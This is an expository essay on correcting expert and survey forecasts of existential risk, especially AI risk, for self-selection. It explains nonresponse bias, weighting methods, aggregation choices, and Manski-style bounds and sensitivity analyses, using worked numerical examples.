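# Correcting expert forecasts of existential risk for self-selection

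## How interest in existential risk and estimates of it come to be correlated

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and forecasters publish probabilities for it, overall and for single causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past frequencies, because the event has never happened, so the published numbers are personal judgements, mostly by people who chose to think about the subject.

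Those people tend to give high estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that in February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Broader groups give lower ones. For *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey from December 2024, the research project AI Impacts questioned people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI was 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The panel includes domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, recruited for their record of accuracy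 on short-run questions. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. The question at the leaders' meeting covered every cause of catastrophe, while AI Impacts asked about AI alone and set no end date. The panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is easier to reach than extinction, but its definition leaves out a future in which people survive but lose control. Still, the gap is in the direction we would expect if interest in the subject and high estimates of it were correlated, and they could be correlated for several different reasons.

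### What an aggregated forecast is

An aggregated forecast combines many people's answers into a single number, usually their mean or median. Suppose five forecasters answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried forecaster had answered 32% instead, the mean would be 10% and the median would still be 5%.

In real surveys on existential risk, a few high answers pull up the mean. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. The mean was 18.3%, nearly twice the median. Among the 59 leaders the mean was 34%, and nine people who answered 70% or more accounted for more than ten of those 34 percentage points.

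Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but missing forecasters can still shift it. If the two forecasters with the lowest estimates in the five-person example don't take part, the median rises from 5% to 10%, and the mean is about 32%.

### When the answer affects who answers

An aggregate's target population is the people whose opinion it is meant to represent, whether or not they took part. Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to take part and that choice may depend on the answer they would give. It biases the aggregate through the response propensity, the probability that a given member of the target population takes part.

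Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers. Half are doubters who would put the risk at 2%, and half are worried researchers who would put it at 20%, so the average opinion is 11%. If each doubter replies with probability 5% and each worried researcher with probability 15%, the surveyor can expect 25 replies from doubters and 75 from worried researchers, with an average estimate of 15.5%. The excess of 4.5 percentage points is nonresponse bias, which is the difference between the respondents' average answer and the target population's, caused by who responds. In general, this bias equals the covariance between people's probability of replying and their answers, divided by the average probability of replying. A low response rate therefore doesn't cause bias on its own. If both groups had replied with probability 10%, the surveyor would still have expected 100 replies, but the expected bias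 would have been zero.

If the surveyor knew the propensities, they could easily correct the average by reweighting, which means counting underrepresented kinds of respondent more and overrepresented kinds less. In the example, counting every doubter three times brings the average back to 11%. In practice, the surveyor knows people's country, field or seniority, but not the opinions of those who never replied. Reweighting by recorded traits works if answers are missing at random, which means that, among people alike in those traits, taking part does not depend on the answer they would give. In the example, this assumption fails unless some recorded trait happens to distinguish doubters from the worried.

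An unselected comparison group would help a good deal, meaning people from the target population whose answers the surveyor obtained regardless of their interest in the subject. Without such a group, an analyst can compute bounds, which are the lowest and highest values of a quantity that the data allow under stated assumptions. The analyst can also do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion.

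Selection can also happen before anyone receives a questionnaire. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists surveys of AI experts separately from surveys of AI safety and governance experts, and the recruitment for the latter shows why. For one of them, the surveyor wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, mostly through a handful of organisations, and 44 replied. All 117 had already chosen the subject as a job. A perfect response rate would have removed nonresponse bias within this group, but the survey would still have excluded AI researchers who had chosen other work.

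### How the correlation arises

People who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to work on preventing it than people who think it fanciful. The organisers of the February 2026 survey describe their respondents as self-selected and probably skewed towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention. A commenter on the survey said that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and don't expect far more capable systems soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

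People with higher estimates need not be much more likely to enter the field, since someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may still think it worth a career, given the stakes. But even mild sorting shifts the average estimate both inside and outside the field. Suppose ten people hold estimates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and the three with the highest estimates go into safety research. The safety researchers now average 9% and everyone else 4%, though nobody has changed their mind and the ten together average 5.5%. The people outside the field are also a selected group, and their average understates the average of all ten.

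Studying existential risk might also raise people's estimates of it, perhaps because the danger seems absurd at first and less so after a year with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, and takes this as a sign that knowledge affects estimates. But self-selection would explain the finding just as well, since people who were never worried had little reason to become familiar with the field.

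Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about ten times the median that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress. The event could not have caused these estimates, but earlier reading could have. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they learn, because a single round of answers cannot separate people who came because they were worried from people who were worried because they had read a lot.

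Interest in existential risk and high estimates of it may also have a common cause. A taste for speculative argument, for example, could make a person both enjoy the subject and take unprecedented events seriously. In an early survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, people in philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields gave almost three times the probability of existential catastrophe that technical AI researchers gave, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Temperament would explain that difference, but so would several other things, including what people in each field read.

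Social networks, like temperament, can produce this correlation, because the friends who bring a person into the field also influence which estimates sound reasonable to them. One critic of the February 2026 survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of related ideas, given them memos by central proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before engaging with the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos got attention. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but the worry also applies to other surveys. In comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier poll of people working on long-term AI risk, readers considered whether respondents had anchored on a forum discussion or leaned towards the pollster's estimate, which was known to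 be high. Where such influence is strong, 59 answers carry much less information than 59 independent ones would.

Some doubters are missing from surveys because they decline to answer. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts when machines would reach human-level ability, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Three responded, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the average of their group. This is weak evidence that the people who did not reply were no more skeptical than those who did, because the question concerned dates rather than danger, and people who answer a second request probably differ from those who, like Dreyfus, refuse outright.

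Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, summarized its 2023 survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader raised the same objection, that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the questionnaire. The survey's name refers to progress in AI and not to risk, which weakens the objection, but people who find all talk of very advanced AI silly could also be put off by the word "progress".

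Doubters can also leave the field after years of working in it. A researcher who studies existential risk and decides that it is small will probably move to another subject, so the next poll of specialists will miss that estimate, which may be among the better-informed ones.

### Selection towards low estimates

Fear of AI can keep people out of AI research. A student who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to avoid a career in building it, and a researcher who comes to think so has a reason to quit. Either choice lowers the average estimate of the risk among AI researchers.

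Fear of AI seems to lead some people to leave the industry and others to join its safety teams. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not control. By October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a growing group of employees had quit AI companies in protest. But quitting is a loose guide to a person's estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz describes one of those who left, David Robinson of OpenAI, as not especially worried about existential risk. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose estimate is at least 10%, said he would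 leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Resignations are also too few to change the results of a large survey much. If 20 researchers with estimates of 50% left a population of 10,000 whose average estimate is 18%, the average would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Choices made before a career begins could have a far larger effect, but they are much harder to observe because people who never entered the field don't appear on any list of authors.

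*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the related suggestion that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers may still give high estimates of risk, since expecting rapid progress may make a person more frightened. One commenter on the earlier poll of people working on long-term risk suggested that publishing estimates under people's names also selects for lower figures. Presumably a researcher with a startling number has more to lose by signing it.

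Self-selection can push estimates up or down, so we can't assume that every published aggregate is too high. A poll of safety researchers very likely overstates the average risk estimate among AI researchers in general. It is much less clear whether a poll of AI researchers overstates or understates the average among, for example, all computer scientists.

### Two targets

So far, "too high" has meant that an estimate overstates what some population believes. It can also mean that the estimate overstates the probability of the catastrophe itself, given the available evidence. An argument for one of these claims can fail to support the other.

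A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared polls of risk specialists to polls of philosophers of religion. The commenter rightly pointed out that most philosophers of religion are theists, and that this is no evidence that most philosophers are. Whether the specialists' view is any evidence that God exists depends on whether studying the arguments led them to believe or they chose the field because they already did.

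The same goes for existential risk. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 20 put it at 20%, and that only those 20 answer a survey. The survey's average is 20%. An analyst who corrected perfectly for self-selection would recover the average opinion of all 100 researchers, 4.8%, which is the first target.

Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 work on existential risk and estimate it at 20%, while the other 80 estimate it at 1%. A survey of the 20 gives an average of 20%, and correcting for self-selection lowers this to 4.8%. Whether the correction makes the estimate more accurate depends on why the 20 gave higher answers. Perhaps all 100 started at 1%, and the 20 spent a year on the subject and found good reasons to go higher. If the evidence supports 15%, the survey average was wrong by 5 points and the corrected figure is wrong by more than 10, because the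 correction averages in the first impressions of people who never studied the subject. Or perhaps nobody learned anything, and the 20 were the most anxious and joined the field for that reason. If the evidence supports 2%, the correction cuts the error from 18 points to less than 3. The survey data are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the correction helps.

Knowing what a population believes is therefore at most an input to the second problem. Setting one's own probability in light of another person's or group's requires a rule, called a deference rule. A sensible rule would give the 20 researchers a lot of weight in the first case and very little extra weight in the second, so it needs information about how they formed their views as well as their estimates.

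## Reweighting a self-selected group of forecasters

Before reweighting a self-selected group, it helps to know how large the nonresponse bias can be and what determines it.

### The bias of the respondents' mean

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 experts, 200 work in safety research and put the risk at 20%, and 800 work in other areas and put it at 2%, so the mean forecast is 5.6%. If each safety researcher has a 40% chance of responding to a survey and each of the others has a 10% chance, the surveyor can expect 80 replies from each group. The respondents' mean forecast would then be 11%, about twice that of the whole population.

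To see where the covariance formula for nonresponse bias comes from, let p be a person's response propensity and y their estimate. People enter the respondents' mean in proportion to p, so its expected value is approximately mean(p × y) / mean(p), where both means run over the whole population. Subtracting the population's mean estimate gives:

bias ≈ [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of p and y. In the example, mean(p × y) is 1.76 percentage points and mean(p) × mean(y) is 0.16 × 5.6, or about 0.90. The covariance is therefore about 0.86 points, and dividing it by the average propensity of 0.16 gives the bias of 5.4 points.

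Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the covariance as the product of the correlation between propensities and answers, the spread of the propensities and the spread of the answers. If any of these is zero, so is the bias. The formula is the same for a survey with an invitation list and a web poll that anyone can join, but the average propensity is usually far lower in the web poll, so the bias can be much larger. Statistics Netherlands got replies from around 60% of the people in its random samples, while a Dutch web survey with 170,000 participants reached only 1.3% of the adult population.

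### Why more replies don't cure it

The covariance formula describes what happens on average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact version for the replies that actually came in. Let r be 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population who answered. Then:

error of the respondents' mean = correlation(r, y) × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation(y)

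The correlation measures how strongly answering is associated with higher estimates, the square root depends only on the fraction who answered, and the standard deviation measures the spread of estimates in the population. If the replies in the example come in exactly as expected, the correlation is 0.33, the square root is 2.29 and the standard deviation is 7.2 points, so their product is 5.4 points.

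Suppose the surveyor writes to 10,000 experts instead of 1,000, with the same mix of opinions and the same propensities. The survey now gets 1,600 replies instead of 160, but f and the correlation are unchanged, so the mean is still 11%. The usual 95% confidence interval shrinks from about 9.6–12.4% to about 10.6–11.4%. Both intervals miss the true value of 5.6%, and the larger survey makes the wrong estimate look more precise. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

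A higher response rate doesn't reliably remove the bias either. If reminders double both propensities, to 80% and 20%, the surveyor gets 160 replies from each group and the mean is again 11%. The square root in Meng's identity falls, but the correlation rises to 0.51 and offsets the fall. Reminders reduce the bias only if they raise the doubters' response rate by a larger factor than the worried group's.

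Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. At that correlation, replies from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same pattern in India. It checked two surveys against official records of first COVID-19 vaccinations, and the survey with about 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with about 2,700.

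Such tiny correlations matter much less for surveys of experts, because the populations are smaller. The error, in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the population. A correlation of 0.005 therefore produces an error of 76 standard errors among US voters but only 0.16 among 1,000 experts. Large correlations can still make expert surveys very inaccurate. The correlation of 0.33 in the example makes the 160 replies less accurate than a random sample of two people.

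The surveyor can't calculate the correlation from the replies alone, because everyone who replied has r = 1. Calculating it requires outside information, such as an election result, and there is no such result for experts' opinions. The identity also covers only the error that comes from who answers. Surveys have other sources of error, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out in a reply to users of Meng's framework. For example, if half the respondents take "disempowerment" to include a bad recession, reweighting the replies won't fix the average.

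### How the weighting methods work

In inverse-propensity weighting, the analyst first estimates each respondent's propensity to reply, usually with a logistic regression on recorded traits. The analyst then weights each respondent by one divided by that propensity and takes the weighted average of the forecasts. In the example, each safety researcher gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and everyone else gets 1/0.1 = 10. The 80 safety researchers then represent 200 people, the 80 others represent 800, and the average is 5.6%.

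The regression needs the traits of people who did not reply. For a survey of published authors, the analyst can look up everyone's field and country. An open poll has no list of the people who could have replied, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky et al., 2026) describes a substitute. The analyst combines the poll with a random sample from the same population, fits a regression that predicts which of the two a person came from, and uses the fitted odds to set the weights. The random sample has to record people's traits but not their forecasts.

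Small propensities make this method sensitive to errors. If the analyst wrongly estimates the second group's propensity at 5%, its members get a weight of 20 and the corrected mean falls to 4%. Analysts often cap extreme weights, which limits the effect of such mistakes but leaves some of the original bias.

Post-stratification does not require estimating each person's probability of responding. The analyst divides the population into cells by recorded traits, averages the answers in each cell, and weights each average by the cell's share of the population. With field as the only trait, the estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. But the number of cells grows quickly as traits are added. Six fields, five regions, four career stages and two kinds of employer make 240 cells, so 160 respondents would leave at least 80 of them empty.

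Multilevel regression with post-stratification is designed for sparse cells. The analyst fits a model that predicts estimates from traits, uses it to predict the average in every cell, including the empty ones, and then weights the predictions by population shares as before. The model pulls cells with few respondents towards a common value. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximate formula for the simplest version:

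cell estimate ≈ (cell mean + d × overall mean) / (1 + d)

Here d is the variance of answers within the cell, divided by the product of the cell's number of respondents and the variance between cells. Suppose four respondents in a cell average 2%, the mean across all respondents is 11%, and answers have a standard deviation of 6 points within the cell and 3 points between cells. Then d is 36 / (4 × 9) = 1, and the cell's estimate is 6.5%. If the cell had 100 respondents with the same average, its estimate would be about 2.3%.

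The overall mean in this formula is the unweighted mean of the self-selected respondents. When the model has little information about a small cell of doubters, it therefore brings back some of the bias it was supposed to remove. Si's remedy is to include traits that predict the answers well, so that the model pulls each cell towards the average for similar people instead. Even then, the analyst needs to know how many people are in each cell. *Bounding MrP* (2026) stresses that this requires the full joint distribution of the traits, not just separate totals for fields, regions and career stages.

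Doubly robust methods combine a model of who responds with a model of what people answer, and the correction works if either model is right. This protects against a badly specified regression, but it doesn't help if both models omit a trait that affects both who responds and what they answer.

### The missing-at-random assumption

Let x stand for a person's recorded traits. Answers are missing at random if, for every x and y:

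P(responds | x, y) = P(responds | x)

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same traits, responding doesn't depend on the answer. Respondents and nonrespondents with the same traits therefore have the same distribution of answers, which is essentially the form of the assumption that *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) uses. Weighting also requires that every kind of person has some chance of responding, or at least that a model can predict the answers of those who have none.

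The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the term "missing at random" in 1976. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that later authors had used it for two different conditions. Rubin's condition concerned only the pattern of missing answers that occurred, while most later authors required the same of every pattern that could have occurred. The equation above is this stronger condition, for a survey in which people decide independently whether to respond.

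To see what happens when the assumption fails, suppose that 720 of the 800 experts outside safety research put the risk at 1% and the other 80 put it at 11%. Their average is still 2%, and the true mean for all 1,000 experts is still 5.6%. The 80 more worried experts respond with probability 40%, as the safety researchers do, and the other 720 with probability 1/15. The surveyor can still expect 80 replies from outside safety research, 32 from the more worried experts and 48 from the rest, but these replies average 5%. Weighting by field gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, compared with a raw mean of 12.5%, so it reduces the error from 6.9 percentage points to 2.4. In general, the remaining bias is the covariance of propensity and estimate within each cell, divided by the cell's average propensity and then averaged over cells by population share.

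The surveyor cannot detect this from the replies. If 480 of the 800 had held the low estimate and 320 the high one, and all had responded with probability 10%, the expected replies would have been the same, and 8% would have been the right answer. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) accordingly describes Rubin's condition as untestable. According to Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, most survey adjustments rely on this condition, although in many practical situations response depends on the answer even among people with the same recorded traits. Surveys about existential risk seem especially likely to have this problem, because worry about the risk is a reason to respond and is also roughly what the survey measures. An analyst who doubts the condition holds can instead use bounds or an explicit model of selection.

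Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose each safety researcher has a 12% chance of responding and each of the 720 doubters has a 10% chance, while the 80 worried experts in other fields never respond, perhaps because they don't want colleagues to know their views. The raw mean is 5.75%, close to the truth because the overrepresentation of safety researchers nearly offsets the absence of the worried experts in other fields. Weighting by field corrects only the overrepresentation, so the estimate drops to 4.8%.

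### Interest as a weighting variable

If interest in existential risk affects who responds to a survey, a surveyor could ask respondents how much they have thought about the subject and give less weight to the most interested. Setting the weights would require knowing how common such interest is in the whole population, including among people who did not respond, and no census records this.

Suppose half of the respondents describe themselves as very interested and give an average forecast of 20%, while the rest average 2%. The corrected mean is 3.8% if 10% of the population is very interested, 5.6% if 20% is, and 9.2% if 40% is. The analyst therefore has to guess how interested the population is, which isn't obviously easier than guessing its average forecast.

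Researchers can sometimes choose a population in which they already know something about everyone's interests. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* reports an experiment of this kind, which tested whether people are more likely to respond to surveys on topics that interest them. The experiment covered five topics, with samples from five populations that had known attributes related to those topics, and also varied the payment for taking part.

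For AI researchers, an analyst could look up who has published on safety, attended a safety workshop or signed a public statement about extinction risk. These measures of interest are coarse, but they are available even for people who never replied. Signing a statement may be the most useful measure, because it nearly answers the survey question. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) says that post-stratification needs variables strongly related to the outcome, and Si likewise puts predicting the answers ahead of predicting who responds. Many worried researchers never sign anything, though, so some selection within the cells would remain.

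A second difficulty is that reweighting could make an estimate of the catastrophe's probability less accurate, even if the analyst knew everyone's level of interest. Interested people may have read more and thought longer, so giving them less weight may discount the best-informed answers along with the most biased ones.

An analyst might want to know what a typical researcher would say after studying existential risk. One approach is to keep only the well-informed respondents and weight them by traits fixed before they began studying it, such as the field of their doctorate, so that they resemble the wider population. This corrects for some of the self-selection without penalising respondents for what they learned. It assumes that, among people with doctorates in the same field, those who studied existential risk hold the views that the others would have reached if they had studied it too.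 This is hard to believe, because people who find the subject absurd seldom study it for long. Analysts could instead weight respondents by their track record on other forecasts, which avoids using their interest in the subject but requires questions whose answers are already known.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The effect of selection also depends on how the forecasts are aggregated. Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability to odds (20% becomes 0.25), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. For yes-or-no questions, this is the same as logarithmic pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) compares logarithmic pooling with the other standard method, the ordinary mean.

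For the original example, with 200 experts at 20% and 800 at 2%, the aggregates come out as follows.

| Aggregate | All 1,000 experts | 160 respondents, unweighted | Respondents, weighted by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 11% | 5.6% |
| Median | 2% | anywhere from 2% to 20% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

In percentage points, the geometric mean of odds has a smaller bias than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, but selection roughly doubles both estimates. Meng's identity applies to log odds as well as to probabilities, so switching to log odds doesn't remove the effect of selection.

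The median of the unweighted responses is undefined because exactly half the respondents gave each answer. It would be 2% if 78 safety researchers had replied instead of 80, and 20% if 82 had, while the mean would barely move from 11%. The median is more stable when answers are spread evenly, because a few extra replies from one side then move it only a little.

A few very high estimates raise the mean much more than the geometric mean of odds. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the tenth raises the mean from 1% to 9.9% and the geometric mean of odds from 1% to 2%.

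Very low estimates affect the geometric mean of odds more than the ordinary mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of pooling 0.1% with 50%, for which the geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pooling) is about 3% and the ordinary mean about 25%. Now suppose nine experts say 10% and a tenth, who finds the idea absurd, says 0.001%. The ordinary mean is 9% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.2%. If the tenth expert doesn't respond, both become 10%, so losing one doubter more than doubles the geometric mean. A single answer of exactly 0% would have made it zero, provided nobody else had answered 100%.

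Some reasons for preferring one aggregate to another are unrelated to selection. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean, in part for someone who trusts the experts but doesn't know which of them to trust. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the experts' evidence, which seems more suitable if each expert knows something the others don't. But a surveyor who chooses the geometric mean of odds should try especially hard to reach people who dismiss existential risk, because their absence distorts that aggregate the most.

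## What can be concluded without an unselected comparison group

Suppose 150 of 1,000 experts answer a survey on existential risk. Half of the 150 estimate the risk at 2% and half at 20%, so their mean estimate is 11%. The surveyor could expect exactly these replies from each of the following populations.

| Population | True mean | Chance of reply at 2% | Chance of reply at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
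| 500 at 2%, 500 at 20% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| 900 at 2%, 100 at 20% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 100 at 2%, 900 at 20% | 18.2% | 75% | 8.3% |

It is easy to construct more. Let q be the response rate and f(y) the share of respondents who give the answer y, and choose any distribution g(y) at all for the nonrespondents. The population then holds the answer y with frequency q·f(y) + (1 − q)·g(y), and the replies come out right if people with that answer respond with propensity:

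p(y) = q·f(y) / [q·f(y) + (1 − q)·g(y)]

This is always between 0 and 1, so every guess about the nonrespondents fits the replies perfectly.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) classifies this as an identification problem, which a larger sample cannot solve.

Knowing the general form of the selection may not help either. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) gives an example in which the probability of responding follows a logistic curve. In one population the outcome averages 0.5 and people with high values respond more often, while in the other it averages 1 and they respond less often. The distribution of outcomes among respondents is the same in both cases, with an average of about 0.62, so an analyst who knew that the curve was logistic still couldn't tell whether that average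 was too high or too low.

The missing-at-random assumption is untestable for the same reason. According to *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable* (2021), Molenberghs and colleagues showed that every missing-at-random model has a counterpart that violates the assumption and fits the observed data equally well. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) notes that the converse also holds.

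### Worst-case bounds

Manski's starting point is to assume nothing about the people who didn't respond. The population mean is a weighted average of the respondents' mean, m, and the nonrespondents' mean, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Therefore:

q·m ≤ population mean ≤ q·m + (1 − q)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey and a mean answer of 16.2% to a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI. The lower bound on the population mean is 0.15 × 16.2%, or about 2.4%, and the upper bound is 85 points higher, at 87.4%. Sampling error moves each bound by only about 0.1 points, because about 1,300 people answered this version of the question and the standard error of their mean is roughly 0.6 points.

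The replies put no bounds on the population median. Nonrespondents make up 85% of the population, so if they all held the same view, that view would be the median, whatever it was. When the response rate is above 50%, the replies do bound the median, and the bounds can be quite tight. At a response rate of 80%, the population median must lie between the respondents' 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles.

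Recorded traits don't narrow these bounds. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show that weighting is useless when nothing is known about the nonrespondents, because those in every weighting group could still hold any view. They calculate the total margin of error for a poll of the 2024 US presidential race with a response rate of 1.4%. The usual calculation put Donald Trump at 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points, while theirs gives 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

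Manski argues that an interval this wide accurately reflects what the data support, and that researchers are tempted to make stronger assumptions because their profession rewards definite findings. But the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, later thought the resulting errors too large to be useful. I would add that pollsters have some reason to dismiss the worst case because election polls have a record of past errors, which surveys about existential risk lack.

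Even so, the midpoint of the interval is a poor estimate here. Dominitz and Manski recommend it for polls because it minimises the largest possible error. For the AI authors it would be 44.9%, which is equivalent to assuming that the nonrespondents average 50%. That assumption is natural for a two-candidate race but odd here, since the median respondent answered 5%.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

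An analyst who is willing to assume something about the nonrespondents can do much better. For the same survey question, the bounds on the population mean are:

| Assumption about the nonrespondents' mean | Population mean |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% to 87.4% |
| No higher than the respondents' | 2.4% to 16.2% |
| Between 2% and 20% | 4.1% to 19.4% |
| Within 4 points of the respondents' | 12.8% to 19.6% |
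| Equal to the respondents' | 16.2% |

Assuming that nonrespondents are no more worried than respondents removes most of the interval. AI authors' average estimate would then be at most 16.2%, though we still couldn't say how far below that it lies. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since people who find the subject silly have a reason to ignore the invitation. But many people ignore surveys because they are busy, and it isn't obvious whether busy researchers are more or less worried than respondents.

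Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. In the election poll, Dominitz and Manski try assuming that support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. The margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 5.1, and the estimate for Trump falls to 49.5%, so the assumption alone turns a clear lead into a near tie.

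A wrong assumption can also produce bounds that exclude the true value. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses a population of six numbers between 0 and 1, of which the analyst sees only 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The worst-case bounds on the mean of all six are 0.05 and 0.55. If the analyst assumes that the average of the unseen numbers is within 0.2 of the average of the seen ones, the upper bound drops to 0.2, below the true mean of 0.417. If someone had picked the three visible numbers at random, the analyst could have calculated how often such a large gap between the seen and unseen averages would arise, but this calculation isn't possible when people select themselves.

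Facts about the population are a safer way to narrow the bounds than assumptions about opinions. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) narrows its intervals using known response rates and population averages of recorded traits. A few such facts were enough to give informative bounds in a study of education and income among volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. For AI authors, an analyst could similarly rule out any pattern of response that implied the wrong share of people working in industry. How much this helps depends on how closely the traits correlate with the authors' risk estimates.

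### How strong selection would have to be

An analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to try a range of assumptions about the nonrespondents. In *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding*, Chen and Heitjan (2023) propose an index of the smallest departure from ignorable nonresponse that would shift an estimate by a chosen amount.

The calculation is easiest for a median. On another question in the 2023 survey, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Suppose people with estimates of at least 5% were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Then the population has 57.8/k people with such estimates for every 42.2 with lower ones. The two groups are equal when k = 57.8/42.2, or about 1.37. If k is larger, most of the population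 is below 5%, and so is the median.

A fairly small difference in response rates is enough to reach this tipping ratio. If 15% of people respond overall, it is reached when 17.3% of the more worried group and 12.7% of the less worried group respond. Differences of about that size do occur. For example, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Because people favour round numbers such as 1% and 5%, the median could fall a long way once the ratio is reached.

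Raising the median to 10% would take stronger selection in the other direction. Only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, so people with that view would have to be less than 0.61 times as likely to respond as the rest. The claim that the median AI author says less than 10% is therefore more robust to selection than the claim that the median AI author says at least 5%.

A similar method works for means. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes bounds due to Aronow and Lee, who cap the ratio between the highest and lowest response propensities. To find the upper bound, the analyst counts every response above a threshold as many times as the cap allows, counts the rest once, and picks the threshold that gives the highest mean. For the lower bound, the analyst gives the extra weight to responses below the threshold and picks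 the threshold that gives the lowest mean.

Suppose ten respondents answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%. Their mean (16.2%) and median (5%) match those for the extinction question, and their spread is similar. If nobody was more than twice as likely to respond as anybody else, the population mean lies between 11.1% and 23.1%. If the limit is five times as likely, the range is 6.8% to 34.6%. These bounds assume that everyone had some chance of responding, so they do not cover people who refuse all such surveys on principle.

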